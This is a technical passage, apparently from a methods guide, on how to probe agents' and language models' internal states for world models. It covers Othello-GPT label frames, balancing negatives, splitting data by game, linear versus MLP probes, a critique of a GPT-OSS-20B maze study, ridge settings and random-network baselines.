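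The relabelling matters because a disc's colour depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. If the network stores m and p but not their product, no linear probe can decode "black", for the same reason that none could decode the knife's place when it depended on whether two latent numbers differed. A probe for "mine" only has to read m. An MLP probe can compute the product itself, which explains why it did well with either set of labels. If the researcher kept only black's turns, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and a linear probe could decode the colour.

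Two studies repeated the test on Othello-GPT. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tried both sets of labels on the released model, while *From States to Dynamics* (2026) used only the relative labels. The table gives each probe's lowest reported error.

| Study | Labels | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | 25.0% | 1.3% |
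| Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | not reported |
| Garg | black, white, empty | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Garg | mine, yours, empty | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| *From States to Dynamics* | mine, yours, empty | 0.5% | not reported |

Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, which probably explains why his MLP probe did so much worse on colours. With the relative labels, the same amount of data was enough for an error of 1.4%. He also trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded who had placed each disc and when, but ignored all flips. They predicted the colours with an error of about 20%, lower than the linear colour probe achieved from the model's activations. The linear colour probe therefore gave no evidence that the model had computed the flips.

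The result also holds for other models, though the numbers are less precise. Chawla and colleagues trained new transformers on standard Othello and its variants, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every game. They worked less well in early layers and in models that had learned two games at once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites 2023 work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports lower scores for a six-layer model, but it measured correlation instead of accuracy, so its scores are hard to compare with the others.

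Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They tested whether a linear map could align one model's internal features with another's, and found high similarity. This supports the idea that the models learn a common board layout, but it doesn't show whose discs they represent.

Probe accuracy also depends on how the state is described. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit once. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes were perfect at decoding whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, and which digits a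 cell could still take.

The two perfect results are related, because a linear probe can decode the candidates from the rows, columns and boxes. Let r, c and k be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. The score 0.5 − r − c − k is positive only if all three are 0, which is exactly when the digit is still a candidate. The probe can't decode the cell's contents in the same way, because even when r, c and k are all 1, the digit may be in other cells and this one may be empty.

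For an agent in a house, "the knife is in the kitchen" and "the knife is in the room with the player" describe the knife's location in two different frames. Only the first stays true when the player leaves the kitchen without the knife. A poor probe score in one frame is a reason to try another before concluding that the agent doesn't represent the knife's location. But a researcher who tries ten frames and reports the best test score will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance, so the frame needs to be chosen on validation games that are separate from the games used for the final score.

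### Negative examples that need the current state

With 99 entities, a TextWorld graph has 9,801 ordered pairs. Few of them are related at any one step, and most of the others never could be. If the negatives are sampled at random, many will be pairs like (sliced, hallway), which a probe can reject from the names alone.

A useful negative is a pair whose label changes during the game. Once the player has left the bedroom, (player, bedroom) is no longer related, and a latent state that never deletes old facts will fail on it. Before the player picks up the carrot, (carrot, player) is not yet related, and a probe that relies on what usually happens in these games will fail on it. The dataset needs both kinds, because if every negative came from before the positive, the probe could use elapsed game time as a cue.

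Each pair should appear equally often as a positive and as a negative, so that a probe can't score well from the pair's identity alone. If a pair has a relation in a share q of its rows, a probe that always gives the more common answer for that pair is right in a share max(q, 1 − q) of them. For (player, kitchen), this probe scores 100% if the pair appears 40 times as a positive and never as a negative, but only 50% if it appears 40 times as each. In the balanced case, any accuracy above 50% must come from the latent state.

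Garg trained a classifier on the wording of true and false statements that place cities in countries, without using a language model. He then tested it on the same statements with the word "not" added, which reverses their truth. It scored 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the city–country pairs it had memorised now had the opposite labels.

The ratio of negatives to positives affects the overall score. With GATA's belief graph from observation generation, the probe classified 70% of positive pairs and 86% of negative pairs correctly. If those two rates stayed fixed, the overall score would vary with the ratio as follows.

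| Positives to negatives | GATA's probe | "No relation" for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

As negatives become more common, the probe's score rises even though the probe is no better. Its advantage over always giving the same answer shrinks from 28 points to zero and then becomes negative. Scoring positives and negatives separately avoids this problem because neither score depends on the ratio between them.

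The ratio of positives to negatives in the training data also affects the probe itself, mainly through its bias. If the proportions change but the positives and negatives each look the same as before, the best bias shifts by the logarithm of the new odds of a positive divided by the old odds. If a probe is trained on equal numbers and then used where negatives are nine times as common as positives, its bias should be lowered by ln 9, or about 2.2. A score of 1.5, a probability of 0.82, then becomes −0.7, a probability of 0.33, and the probe's answer changes from yes to no.

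Kniazev and Fijalkow had this problem with Sudoku. They trained their row, column and box probes at the start of the puzzle, when many digits were missing, and applied them unchanged as the grid filled up. Exact match fell towards zero. The probes still ranked every present digit above every absent one (an AUC of 1.0), so the information was still there, but the threshold was wrong for a nearly full grid.

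### Keeping episodes apart

The steps of one episode are nearly identical. A player may spend ten steps in the kitchen while the map and most of the objects stay where they are. If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of all steps to training, a test step with a neighbour on each side will have at least one of them in the training set 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²).

A linear probe can easily exploit this. Suppose each of 100 games leaves its own constant pattern in a latent state of 512 numbers, for example because each has a different recipe. If the 100 patterns are linearly independent, then however the games are labelled, some weighted sum of the 512 numbers gives every game its label. The probe can then predict whether the fridge is north of the hallway from the game's pattern alone. It will be right on every held-out step from those 100 games but no better than guessing on a new game.

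Each game should therefore fall entirely on one side of the data split. Li and colleagues split pairs of latent state and square label at random, so the same game can appear on both sides. The difference between the two frames doesn't depend on this, because Nanda and colleagues and Garg both found it on whole held-out games. Garg used 60% of his 1,000 games for fitting, chose the layer and probe type on another 20%, and scored the result once on the remaining 20%.

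Even when the training and test sets contain different games, they can share positions. Othello has only four legal first moves, so early positions recur on both sides of any split, and reporting results for later steps separately helps. The agent may also have trained on games that the probe has not. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained its chess probes on 50,000 games from the model's own training set. Testing whether an agent tracks unfamiliar games requires games that neither the agent nor the probe has trained on.

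Some claims need a stricter split. To claim that a probe can read "in" for any object, for example, the researcher should keep all pairs containing a particular object, such as the apple, out of training. This only works for a probe that shares its weights across entities, because a separate probe for each square or object would have no training data for the one left out. A milder version holds out combinations. The training set might contain the carrot on the table and the apple in the fridge, and the test set the carrot in the fridge. The probe has then been trained on both entities and the relation, but can't have memorised the answer.

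Holding out whole groups can change the conclusion. Garg re-examined a 2024 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2 language models. For New York City, the probe on the larger model explained 36% of the variation, but Garg could explain 33% from the spelling of the place names alone. Many of those names contain a borough or street number. When the original study held out entire boroughs, its probes did only slightly better than chance.

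The number of games also limits the precision of the score. Suppose 20 test games supply 500 rows each, or n = 10,000 in total. If the correctness of two rows from the same game has a correlation ρ, the data are worth about

n / (1 + (500 − 1)ρ)

independent rows. Even with ρ as low as 0.1, that is only 196. For an accuracy of 0.78, the 95% margin of error is then about six points, whereas a calculation that treated all the rows as independent would give less than one. More games help far more than additional steps from the same ones. Garg's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole games.

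### A specification for a new agent

The table lists what to fix before training a probe, with example entries for an agent in a cooking game.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | "at", "in", "on" and "is", for every object the player has met |
| Label source | The simulator's predicates, saved at every step |
| Knowledge limit | Only what the player has observed; undiscovered facts are "unknown" and left out |
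| Frame | Named room, with "same room as the player" as the alternative; choice made on validation games |
| Reading point | Last token of the observation, before the agent reasons |
| Negatives | For each positive, the same pair at a step when it is unrelated, half from before and half from after |
| Ratio | 1 to 1, with separate scores for positives and negatives |
| Split | 600 games for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, all new to the agent |
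| Extra test | Object–place combinations that never occur in the probe's training data |
| Separate scores | Facts visible in the current room, and facts the agent must remember |

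## Choosing the probe and its inputs

Two probes can differ by more than forty points on the same agent, labels and test games. The difference may come from the agent's latent state, but it may also come from the probe's formula, how the researcher feeds it the entity names, or the training settings.

### Linear, bilinear and MLP probes

Suppose an agent's latent state z has 512 numbers, and the researcher identifies each entity by a fixed code of 100 numbers. For a pair of entities, hᵢ is the code of the first and hⱼ is the code of the second. The table gives four possible probes for one relation, such as "at".

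| Probe | Score | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for a single fact | w·z + b | 513 |
| Linear, for any pair | a·z + u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + b | 713 |
| Bilinear, for any second entity | zᵀWhⱼ + b | 51,201 |
| MLP with 1,024 hidden units, for any pair | m·ReLU(W[z, hᵢ, hⱼ] + c) + b | 731,137 |

The expression zᵀWhⱼ multiplies every number in z by every number in hⱼ, gives each product its own weight, and adds the results. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the MLP compute more than a weighted sum.

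A good score from the bilinear probe supports much the same conclusion as a good score from a linear probe for a single fact. For any one entity, Whⱼ is a list of 512 weights, so the probe's output is still a weighted sum of the entries of z. If both inputs come from the agent, such as its activations at the words "knife" and "kitchen", the probe multiplies two parts of the latent state together. A good score then doesn't show that a weighted sum would have been enough.

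A good score from an MLP probe shows that its inputs determine the fact, at least approximately, but not how much of the computation the probe did itself. If the MLP had enough data and trained properly, a bad score is better evidence that the fact is missing from the inputs than a bad score from a linear probe.

Researchers disagree about whether to use simple or expressive probes. Some prefer simple probes because they can compute so little that a good score is attributable to the representation. Hewitt and Liang's warning about expressive probes supports this view. Others prefer expressive probes because the agent's later layers are non-linear, so the agent can use facts that no weighted sum recovers.

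*LeWorldModel* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. It introduces a world model, a network that encodes camera images as vectors and predicts how actions will change them. In its TwoRoom environment, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The researchers probed for the dot's position in their own model and in DINO-WM, a world model built on a pre-trained image encoder. With linear probes, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.996 for LeWorldModel and 0.824 for DINO-WM. With MLP probes, it was 1.000 and 0.999. DINO-WM's vectors therefore did contain the position, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully recover, and the linear result alone would suggest that much of it had been lost. DINO-WM also reached more goals than LeWorldModel in this environment, so storing the position in this form did not obviously hurt its performance.

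Using an MLP probe instead of a linear one did not always help much. For the angle of a robot arm's gripper, the correlation for LeWorldModel rose only from 0.124 with a linear probe to 0.213 with an MLP, while an MLP on DINO-WM reached 0.917. Since an MLP could recover the angle from DINO-WM's encoding, the images evidently contained it, and LeWorldModel's encoding had probably lost most of it.

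Reporting both a linear probe and an MLP is therefore more informative than reporting only one. Selectivity, which compares accuracy on real labels with accuracy on random ones, helps to show how much an expressive probe can memorise. But the difference between the two probes' results is informative about the agent only if the linear probe could have expressed the answer using the inputs it was given.

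### Why an additive probe can't follow the player

A linear probe for any pair is attractive because 713 numbers cover the whole house. Its score adds separate contributions from the state and from the two entities, so it is an additive probe. Suppose the first entity is always the player, and the second is either the kitchen or the bedroom. At step t, the kitchen's score minus the bedroom's is

(a·zₜ + u·h_player + v·h_kitchen + b) − (a·zₜ + u·h_player + v·h_bedroom + b) = v·(h_kitchen − h_bedroom)

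The latent state cancels out, so a probe that ranks the kitchen above the bedroom at one step does so at every step of every game.

Suppose the player is in the bedroom at step 1 and the kitchen at step 2. Let c₁ and c₂ be the parts of the score at steps 1 and 2 that are the same for both rooms, and let r_B and r_K be the contributions of the bedroom and the kitchen.

| Step | Room | Is the player there? | Score |
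|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bedroom | yes | c₁ + r_B |
| 1 | kitchen | no | c₁ + r_K |
| 2 | bedroom | no | c₂ + r_B |
| 2 | kitchen | yes | c₂ + r_K |

To get every row right, the probe must give positive scores to the two "yes" rows and negative scores to the two "no" rows. The "yes" scores would then have a positive sum and the "no" scores a negative sum. But both sums equal c₁ + c₂ + r_B + r_K, so no weights can get every row right. Some weights get three rows right, but training doesn't lead to them. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when all four scores are 0, so the trained probe gives every row a probability of 0.5.

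Changing the size of the latent state or the amount of data would not change this result. The probe would fail even if one number in z were 1 whenever the player was in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. A researcher who saw only the score could easily conclude that the agent had lost track of the player.

Linear classifiers of word meaning have the same limit. In *Relations such as Hypernymy*, Roller and Erk (2016) analysed a linear classifier that takes the vectors of two words and decides whether one implies the other, as "cat" implies "animal". They showed that its score has a separate term for each word and no term that depends on both. Such a classifier will also accept that a sofa is an animal, because "animal" looks like the name of a category. For this reason, *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) tested a version with a hidden layer.

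These classifiers often scored well anyway. Roller and Erk found that the classifiers had learned to detect words that occur in phrases like "animals such as cats", a useful clue that a word names a category. Holding out words doesn't necessarily remove such clues. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) gives the example of "device" in the training data and "appliance" in the test data, two similar words that both name categories. An additive probe of an agent could likewise learn that food is usually in the kitchen and apply this to a new food with a similar code, without using the agent's state.

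### Letting the state and the entities interact

The simplest remedy is a separate probe for each fact. If the kitchen and the bedroom have their own weights, the difference between their scores is (w_K − w_B)·z + (b_K − b_B), which can change sign as the player moves. Li and colleagues' Othello probes had this form, with one classifier for each square. The number of parameters grows with the number of facts. GATA's hidden vector has 64 numbers, but separate linear probes for all 98,010 entries in its belief graph would need 65 × 98,010 = 6,370,650 trainable parameters. Many of those probes would never have a positive example.

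A bilinear term makes the weights depend on the entity's code. Suppose z is (1, 0) when the player is in the bedroom and (0, 1) when the player is in the kitchen, and hⱼ is (1, 0) for the bedroom and (0, 1) for the kitchen. If W is the identity matrix, zᵀWhⱼ is 1 for the room that contains the player and 0 for the other. With a bias of −0.5, the probe classifies all four rows of the table correctly. Because all rooms share W, the researcher can also test the probe on a room that was absent from its training data.

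This bilinear probe is enough to follow the player, but not to follow the player and the knife at once. Suppose the player is in the kitchen and the knife in the bedroom, and later they have swapped rooms. Let the probe use all products of two inputs: z with hᵢ, z with hⱼ, and hᵢ with hⱼ. For a given first entity, the kitchen's score minus the bedroom's is then f(z) + g(hᵢ), where f depends only on the state and g only on the entity. The correct signs are:

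| | Player | Knife |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | f(z₁) + g(h_player) > 0 | f(z₁) + g(h_knife) < 0 |
| After the swap | f(z₂) + g(h_player) < 0 | f(z₂) + g(h_knife) > 0 |

The two positive expressions have the same sum as the two negative ones, so the probe fails again. The task requires either a probe that uses products of all three inputs or a separate bilinear probe for each object that moves.

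GATA's probe avoids the problem because its main input is Gᵢⱼ, the slice of the belief graph for the pair. When the player walks from the bedroom to the kitchen, the ten numbers for (player, bedroom) and the ten for (player, kitchen) can change in opposite directions, and the probe can detect both changes with a single set of ten weights. A recurrent vector or a language model's activations are not divided into a separate slice for each pair.

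It is therefore hard to explain how an additive probe could have got 61% of positive pairs right for Tr-DRQN, the rival agent without a graph. Adhikari and colleagues may have combined the vector with the entities in a richer way than the paper describes.

### Maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B

The additive format matters for Arghal, Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate square grids with walls to reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. To test whether the model had an internal map, they took its activations at the end of the prompt, appended the x and y coordinates of a cell, and trained a probe to predict what the cell contained. The possible labels were agent, goal, wall, open, and padding for positions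 outside a smaller grid.

Arghal and colleagues report an accuracy of around 70% for a two-layer MLP with 1,024 hidden units and 39.1% for a linear probe. They conclude that the model probably encodes the environment non-linearly. They give the scores by grid size on their conference poster.

| Grid | MLP probe | Linear probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 52.1 |
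| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 40.7 |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 43.1 |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 43.1 |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 29.9 |

The 39.1% appears to be the linear probe's best result, from the largest grids. However, the paper's text attributes it to the 11 × 11 grids, where it reports 75.7% for the MLP. The linear probe averaged about 29%.

The linear probe could not have produced these maps correctly, whatever the activations contained. All cells of a grid share the same activations, so the score for each class is a constant plus a multiple of x and a multiple of y. Along a row, the "wall" score minus the "open" score therefore changes by the same amount with each cell. If this difference is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere in between, and the same holds for "wall" against every other class. A probe that marks both ends of a row as wall must then mark the whole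 row as wall. Walls enclose the example grids in the paper, so this problem affects almost every row.

The MLP probe has no such limit, and it would beat the linear probe even if the model's encoding were perfectly linear. Suppose two weighted sums of the activations gave the agent's coordinates, X and Y, exactly. The following score is positive only at the agent's cell:

0.5 − |x − X| − |y − Y|

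Suppose a probe receives the coordinates (x, y) of a cell and activations that linearly encode the agent's position (X, Y). The score 0.5 − |x − X| − |y − Y| is positive only at the agent's cell. For an agent at (3, 5), it is 0.5 at that cell and −0.5 at (3, 6). An MLP can compute this score with four hidden units, since |x − X| = ReLU(x − X) + ReLU(X − x), but a linear probe can't compute it from the same inputs. Giving each cell its own code instead of two coordinates would let a linear probe learn where the outer wall usually is, but the difference between its outputs for any two cells still wouldn't depend on the activations.

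Arghal and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, which is an inference from the algebra and their description of the inputs. It doesn't show that the encoding is linear. But this input format would produce the gap between the probes whether the encoding was linear or non-linear, so the gap is poor evidence for a non-linear encoding.

Another result in the paper fits this reading. The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's distance from the goal, which is a single number for each grid, so the probe doesn't need to combine the activations with a cell. Before the model reasoned about its move, the linear probe had an R² of 0.42 and the MLP had 0.40. After reasoning, the linear probe had 0.47 and the MLP had 0.36. The MLP had a lower mean absolute error, with 3.16 steps against 3.40 before reasoning and 2.67 against 3.13 after. Neither probe's lead was close to the one for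 maps. However, the model could encode distance linearly while encoding the walls in some other way.

A more direct test would be to train a separate linear probe for each cell on the same activations. If the input is the 2,880 activations of one token, 225 such probes with five classes each would have about 3.24 million trainable parameters in total, close to the MLP's 2.96 million. The study's linear probe would have had 14,415.

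The linear scores were probably so low because the researchers repeated examples of the rarer classes until every class was equally common in the training data. A probe that can't tell the cells apart then isn't trained to favor "wall" over "goal", although a real grid has many walls and one goal. The input format doesn't explain the low scores, because a probe that ignored its input and always predicted "wall" would score at least 49%, far above 20.3%. The border alone makes up 24 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 grid enclosed by walls.

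The same rebalancing may explain part of the blur in the MLP's maps. On 15 × 15 grids, the MLP marked the true goal cell as "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the cells it marked were correct, or about twelve marked cells for each real goal. When the researchers took only the cell with the highest goal probability, it was on average less than two steps from the true location. The activations may therefore contain a sharper map than the blurred one.

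Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map, and took this as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs. But there are only four possible moves, so a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look optimal, and the 57.9% should be compared with the percentage for such maps.

They took more care to account for the probe's own abilities when they decoded the agent's next ten moves. The probe was a small transformer that predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to work out later ones. They compared versions with one, two and four layers, and argued that the largest should do best if the probe were solving the maze itself. With activations from after the model's reasoning, the one-layer version predicted the next move correctly 50.6% of the time and the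 two-layer version 66.5%, while four layers brought no consistent improvement. This is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself, but with only 3,000 training trajectories, the four-layer version may have overfitted.

### Layers, tokens and training settings

A language model has activations at every layer and token, and the fact may be easier to decode from some than from others. On the 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues compared layers 7, 15 and 23 and found that layer 15 gave the most accurate maps, although the goal was already decodable at layer 7. Researchers should use validation games to choose both the frame and the layer, and should report the scores for all layers.

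The choice of token can make the probe's task trivial. Each grid cell in these prompts was its own token, so the activations at that token would almost certainly reveal what the cell contained. Arghal and colleagues instead used the tokens that close the prompt, which are the same for every grid. The activations at those tokens can contain information about a wall only if the model has carried it over from the grid.

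Probe accuracy also depends on whether the model has already reasoned. The MLP's accuracy was 75% before reasoning and 60% after it. This comparison needs a separate probe at each point, because a probe trained at one point may fail at the other only because the same information is encoded in different directions in the activations.

Most probes also need regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't fit noise. Ridge regression, a common choice for numerical targets such as positions, minimises

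Σ (y − w·z)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty depends on the scale of the inputs. If a latent number varies by 0.01 instead of 1, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to get the same effect, and pays a penalty 10,000 times as large. Without a correction, the probe may ignore a number that carries the fact perfectly well.

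The usual correction is to standardise each latent number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both statistics should come from the training games alone. Suppose one latent number counts the rooms visited, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training games, and the test games are larger, with a mean of 5. Standardising a test value of 5 with the training statistics gives 3, which is unusually high. Using the test set's own statistics gives 0, the same as an average training state, which hides the difference the test was meant to expose.

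Numerical targets need similar treatment when one probe predicts several of them. *H-JEPA* (2026), a study of world models for visual planning, standardises the targets before fitting a separate MLP for each entity, such as the cube or the gripper. Standardising keeps quantities with large numerical scales from dominating the loss. *H-JEPA* also divides the final error by the variance of the target, so that errors for different quantities can be compared.

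The researcher should choose λ on validation games, separately for each latent state being compared, since a value that suits one may be too strong for another. The researcher can also use these games to check whether there is enough training data. If the validation score is still rising as the training set grows from 300 to 600 games, the score partly reflects the size of the dataset. Probes with more trainable parameters usually need more examples, which probably explains why Garg's MLP probe did poorly on Othello disc colours.

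### How a difference between two encoders disappeared

An independent reproduction of LeWorldModel shows how misleading such settings can be. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, trained the model on TwoRoom with two data pipelines that differed mainly in how they prepared the actions and pixels. During training, a linear probe regularly tested whether the encoder's output contained the dot's position. Its R² ranged from 0.9922 to 0.9974 with the first pipeline and from 0.9305 to 0.9525 with the second, so the second encoder seemed worse by about 0.05.

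Singh then tested both encoders on the same 4,000 frames, fitting a ridge probe on 80% of them and scoring it on the remaining 20%. The ridge probes scored 0.9977 and 0.9971, and MLP probes scored 0.9994 on both encoders. Singh explains that the probe used during training had far fewer examples, so the ridge penalty dominated the fit.

For example, with one standardised input and no noise, ridge regression multiplies the correct weight by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of examples, so R² is 1 − (λ/(n + λ))². If λ is 100, the same encoder gets an R² of 0.94 with 300 examples and 0.999 with 3,200.

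This may have affected the second encoder more because its output varied along more directions, effectively 68 of its 192 dimensions compared with 19 for the first. A penalised probe with few examples tends to do worse when the information is spread out. Singh doesn't draw this connection, and the reproduction's one training run per pipeline isn't enough to test it.

Papers may also use different measures, which makes their results harder to compare. The original LeWorldModel result of 0.996 is a correlation, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.992 at best, while Singh's 0.9977 is an R². A correlation also ignores errors of scale and offset. When *LeWorldModel* compared linear probes for the agent's location in Push-T, a task about pushing a block, the correlations were similar, at 0.977 for DINO-WM and 0.974 for LeWorldModel, but DINO-WM's mean squared error was 1.888, about 36 times LeWorldModel's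 0.052.

The agreement between Singh's two encoders is also weak evidence about the rest of the model. The network that predicts the next encoding had a held-out loss of 0.3064 with the first pipeline and 0.0086 with the second. The probe was applied only to the encoder, so its score could not reflect this difference.

Singh got an even more misleading result in earlier planning tests, which used a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom to save computing time. The imitation looked almost the same as the original. For three training runs, the planner did worse than random actions, while the position probe's R² stayed at 0.99. The probe's data came from the real environment, but the planner received images from the imitation. The encodings of the imitation images lay a median distance of 61.03 from the nearest encoding of a real image, compared with 2.43 between neighbouring encodings of real images.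 A probe's test data should therefore include states that the agent encounters when it acts for itself. GATA's probe used only states from expert walkthroughs.

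## Lower baselines: random features, untrained networks and random labels

Suppose a linear probe can tell from an agent's latent state whether the knife is in the kitchen, with 84% accuracy on new games. A lower baseline is the score the same probe would reach without the information the agent learned. Researchers remove that information in four main ways. Each leaves something different in place, so the four baselines can differ widely for the same agent.

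### Four baselines and what they rule out

The majority baseline needs no probe and always predicts the most common label in the training data. If it predicts that the knife is in the kitchen, and this is true in 60% of the test rows, it scores 60%. Beating this baseline shows only that a probe has learned more than how common each label is. In a dataset of entity pairs, the baseline should predict the most common label for each pair.

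The random-number baseline replaces the latent state with noise of the same size and keeps everything else, including any other inputs to the probe. If the latent state was the only input, the probe can do no better than the majority guess on new games, so this baseline adds almost nothing. It is useful when the probe also receives entity codes, as in the test with GATA's random graphs. If the probe scores higher with the real latent state than with noise, the codes, label frequencies and training procedure alone did not produce its score.

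The untrained-network baseline runs a copy of the agent with random weights on the real observations and trains a new probe on its latent states. Suppose this probe scores 75%, compared with 60% for guessing the majority class and 84% for the probe on the trained agent. Then 15 of the 24 points the agent's probe gains over the majority guess were available without training the agent. If the agent's probe beats this baseline, the architecture and the observations alone can't explain its full accuracy.

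The random-label baseline keeps the trained agent's latent states but replaces the labels with random ones that a probe can only memorise. If the probe does badly on them, its score on the real labels probably didn't come from memorising which label goes with which recurring word, room or object. Beating this baseline is no evidence that the agent learned the probed fact, because a probe on an untrained network can beat it too.

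### Why random numbers are the weakest test

Noise is independent of the observation, so it contains no information about the knife. An untrained network computes its latent state from the observation using random weights that stay the same from one step to the next, so different observations generally produce different latent states. If no two observations produce the same latent state, the latent state keeps all the information the observation contains about the knife.

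Even a linear probe can do exactly as much with the output of a single untrained linear layer as with the original observation, as long as the layer's random matrix A is invertible. The layer multiplies the observation x by A, so the probe's score is w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, which is a weighted sum of the entries of x.

A non-linear layer can make a fact easier to decode, even with random weights. In the earlier puzzle, the knife is in the kitchen exactly when one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 and the other is 0, and no weighted sum of the two solves it. Suppose an untrained layer outputs x₁, x₂ and u = ReLU(0.7x₁ + 1.2x₂ − 1), with weights that were not chosen to solve the puzzle.

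| x₁ | x₂ | u | Knife in kitchen | x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 3u − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | yes | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | no | −0.7 |

The last column is the output of a linear probe on the three numbers, and its sign is correct in every row. The probe's weights came from training the probe, and the network supplied a random unit.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state that if a fact varies smoothly enough with the input, a linear probe can decode it to any desired accuracy from enough random features. These features are random functions of the input, unlike the noise in the random-number baseline. They tested this by passing two hidden numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a small network. When the network's weights were random, the linear probe's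 R² reached about 1 at roughly 100 hidden units. Networks trained to output the two numbers did no better at that size.

The trained and untrained networks did differ when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the test and predicted the features from the two hidden numbers. At 1,024 hidden units, the two numbers accounted for 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and 78% without the penalty. In untrained networks the share was about 20%. The hidden numbers could be decoded from the untrained features, but they didn't account for most of the variation in those features. An agent's latent state has to carry many facts, so a low share for any one of them isn't a problem. The reverse test is more informative when the features are predicted from all the facts the agent needs.

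For facts the agent must remember, the untrained baseline depends on how long ago the agent saw them. For example, an untrained recurrent network might rotate its hidden vector at each step, shrink it to 0.9 of its length and add the new observation. An observation from 10 steps ago then has 35% of its original size (0.9¹⁰), and one from 30 steps ago has 4%. A linear probe can make up for this with larger weights, but the ridge penalty on those weights is more than 500 times larger for the 30-step-old observation than for a new one. A hidden vector of 64 numbers also can't keep more than 64 independent past values linearly separate. Researchers should therefore compare trained and untrained networks separately for recent and old facts. If the trained network's lead grows with the delay, that is good evidence that the agent has learned to remember.

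### Untrained encoders on Atari games

The amount of information that an untrained network of ordinary size passes on has to be measured by experiment. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) did this for 22 Atari 2600 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. The console keeps its game state in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used commented versions of the games' code to work out which bytes held the player's position, the ball, the score and so on, and obtained 308 labelled variables.

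They compared encoders that turn each screen image into 256 numbers. All had the same architecture, a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. One kept its random weights. Four learned without labels:

- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image and reconstructs it;
- a network that predicts the pixels of the next image;
- contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which learns to pick out the true later state from false ones;
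- Anand and colleagues' own method, ST-DIM, which learns to tell whether patches of two images come from consecutive moments.

The last encoder learned from the labels themselves, together with its probe, and served as an upper baseline.

Each variable had its own linear probe with 256 classes, one for each value a byte can take, trained on 35,000 frames and tested on 10,000. Duplicates between the two sets were removed, and variables that hardly changed were left out. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on frames from a player that moved at random.

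| Variables | Majority | Untrained CNN | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as a ball | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
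| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

ST-DIM scores 0.54 above the majority baseline, and the untrained CNN scores 0.30 above it, more than half as much. Anand and colleagues suggest that the convolutional architecture may explain the untrained network's gain. The same filter runs over the whole screen, so when an object moves to the right, it also moves to the right in the filter's output, whatever the filter's weights are.

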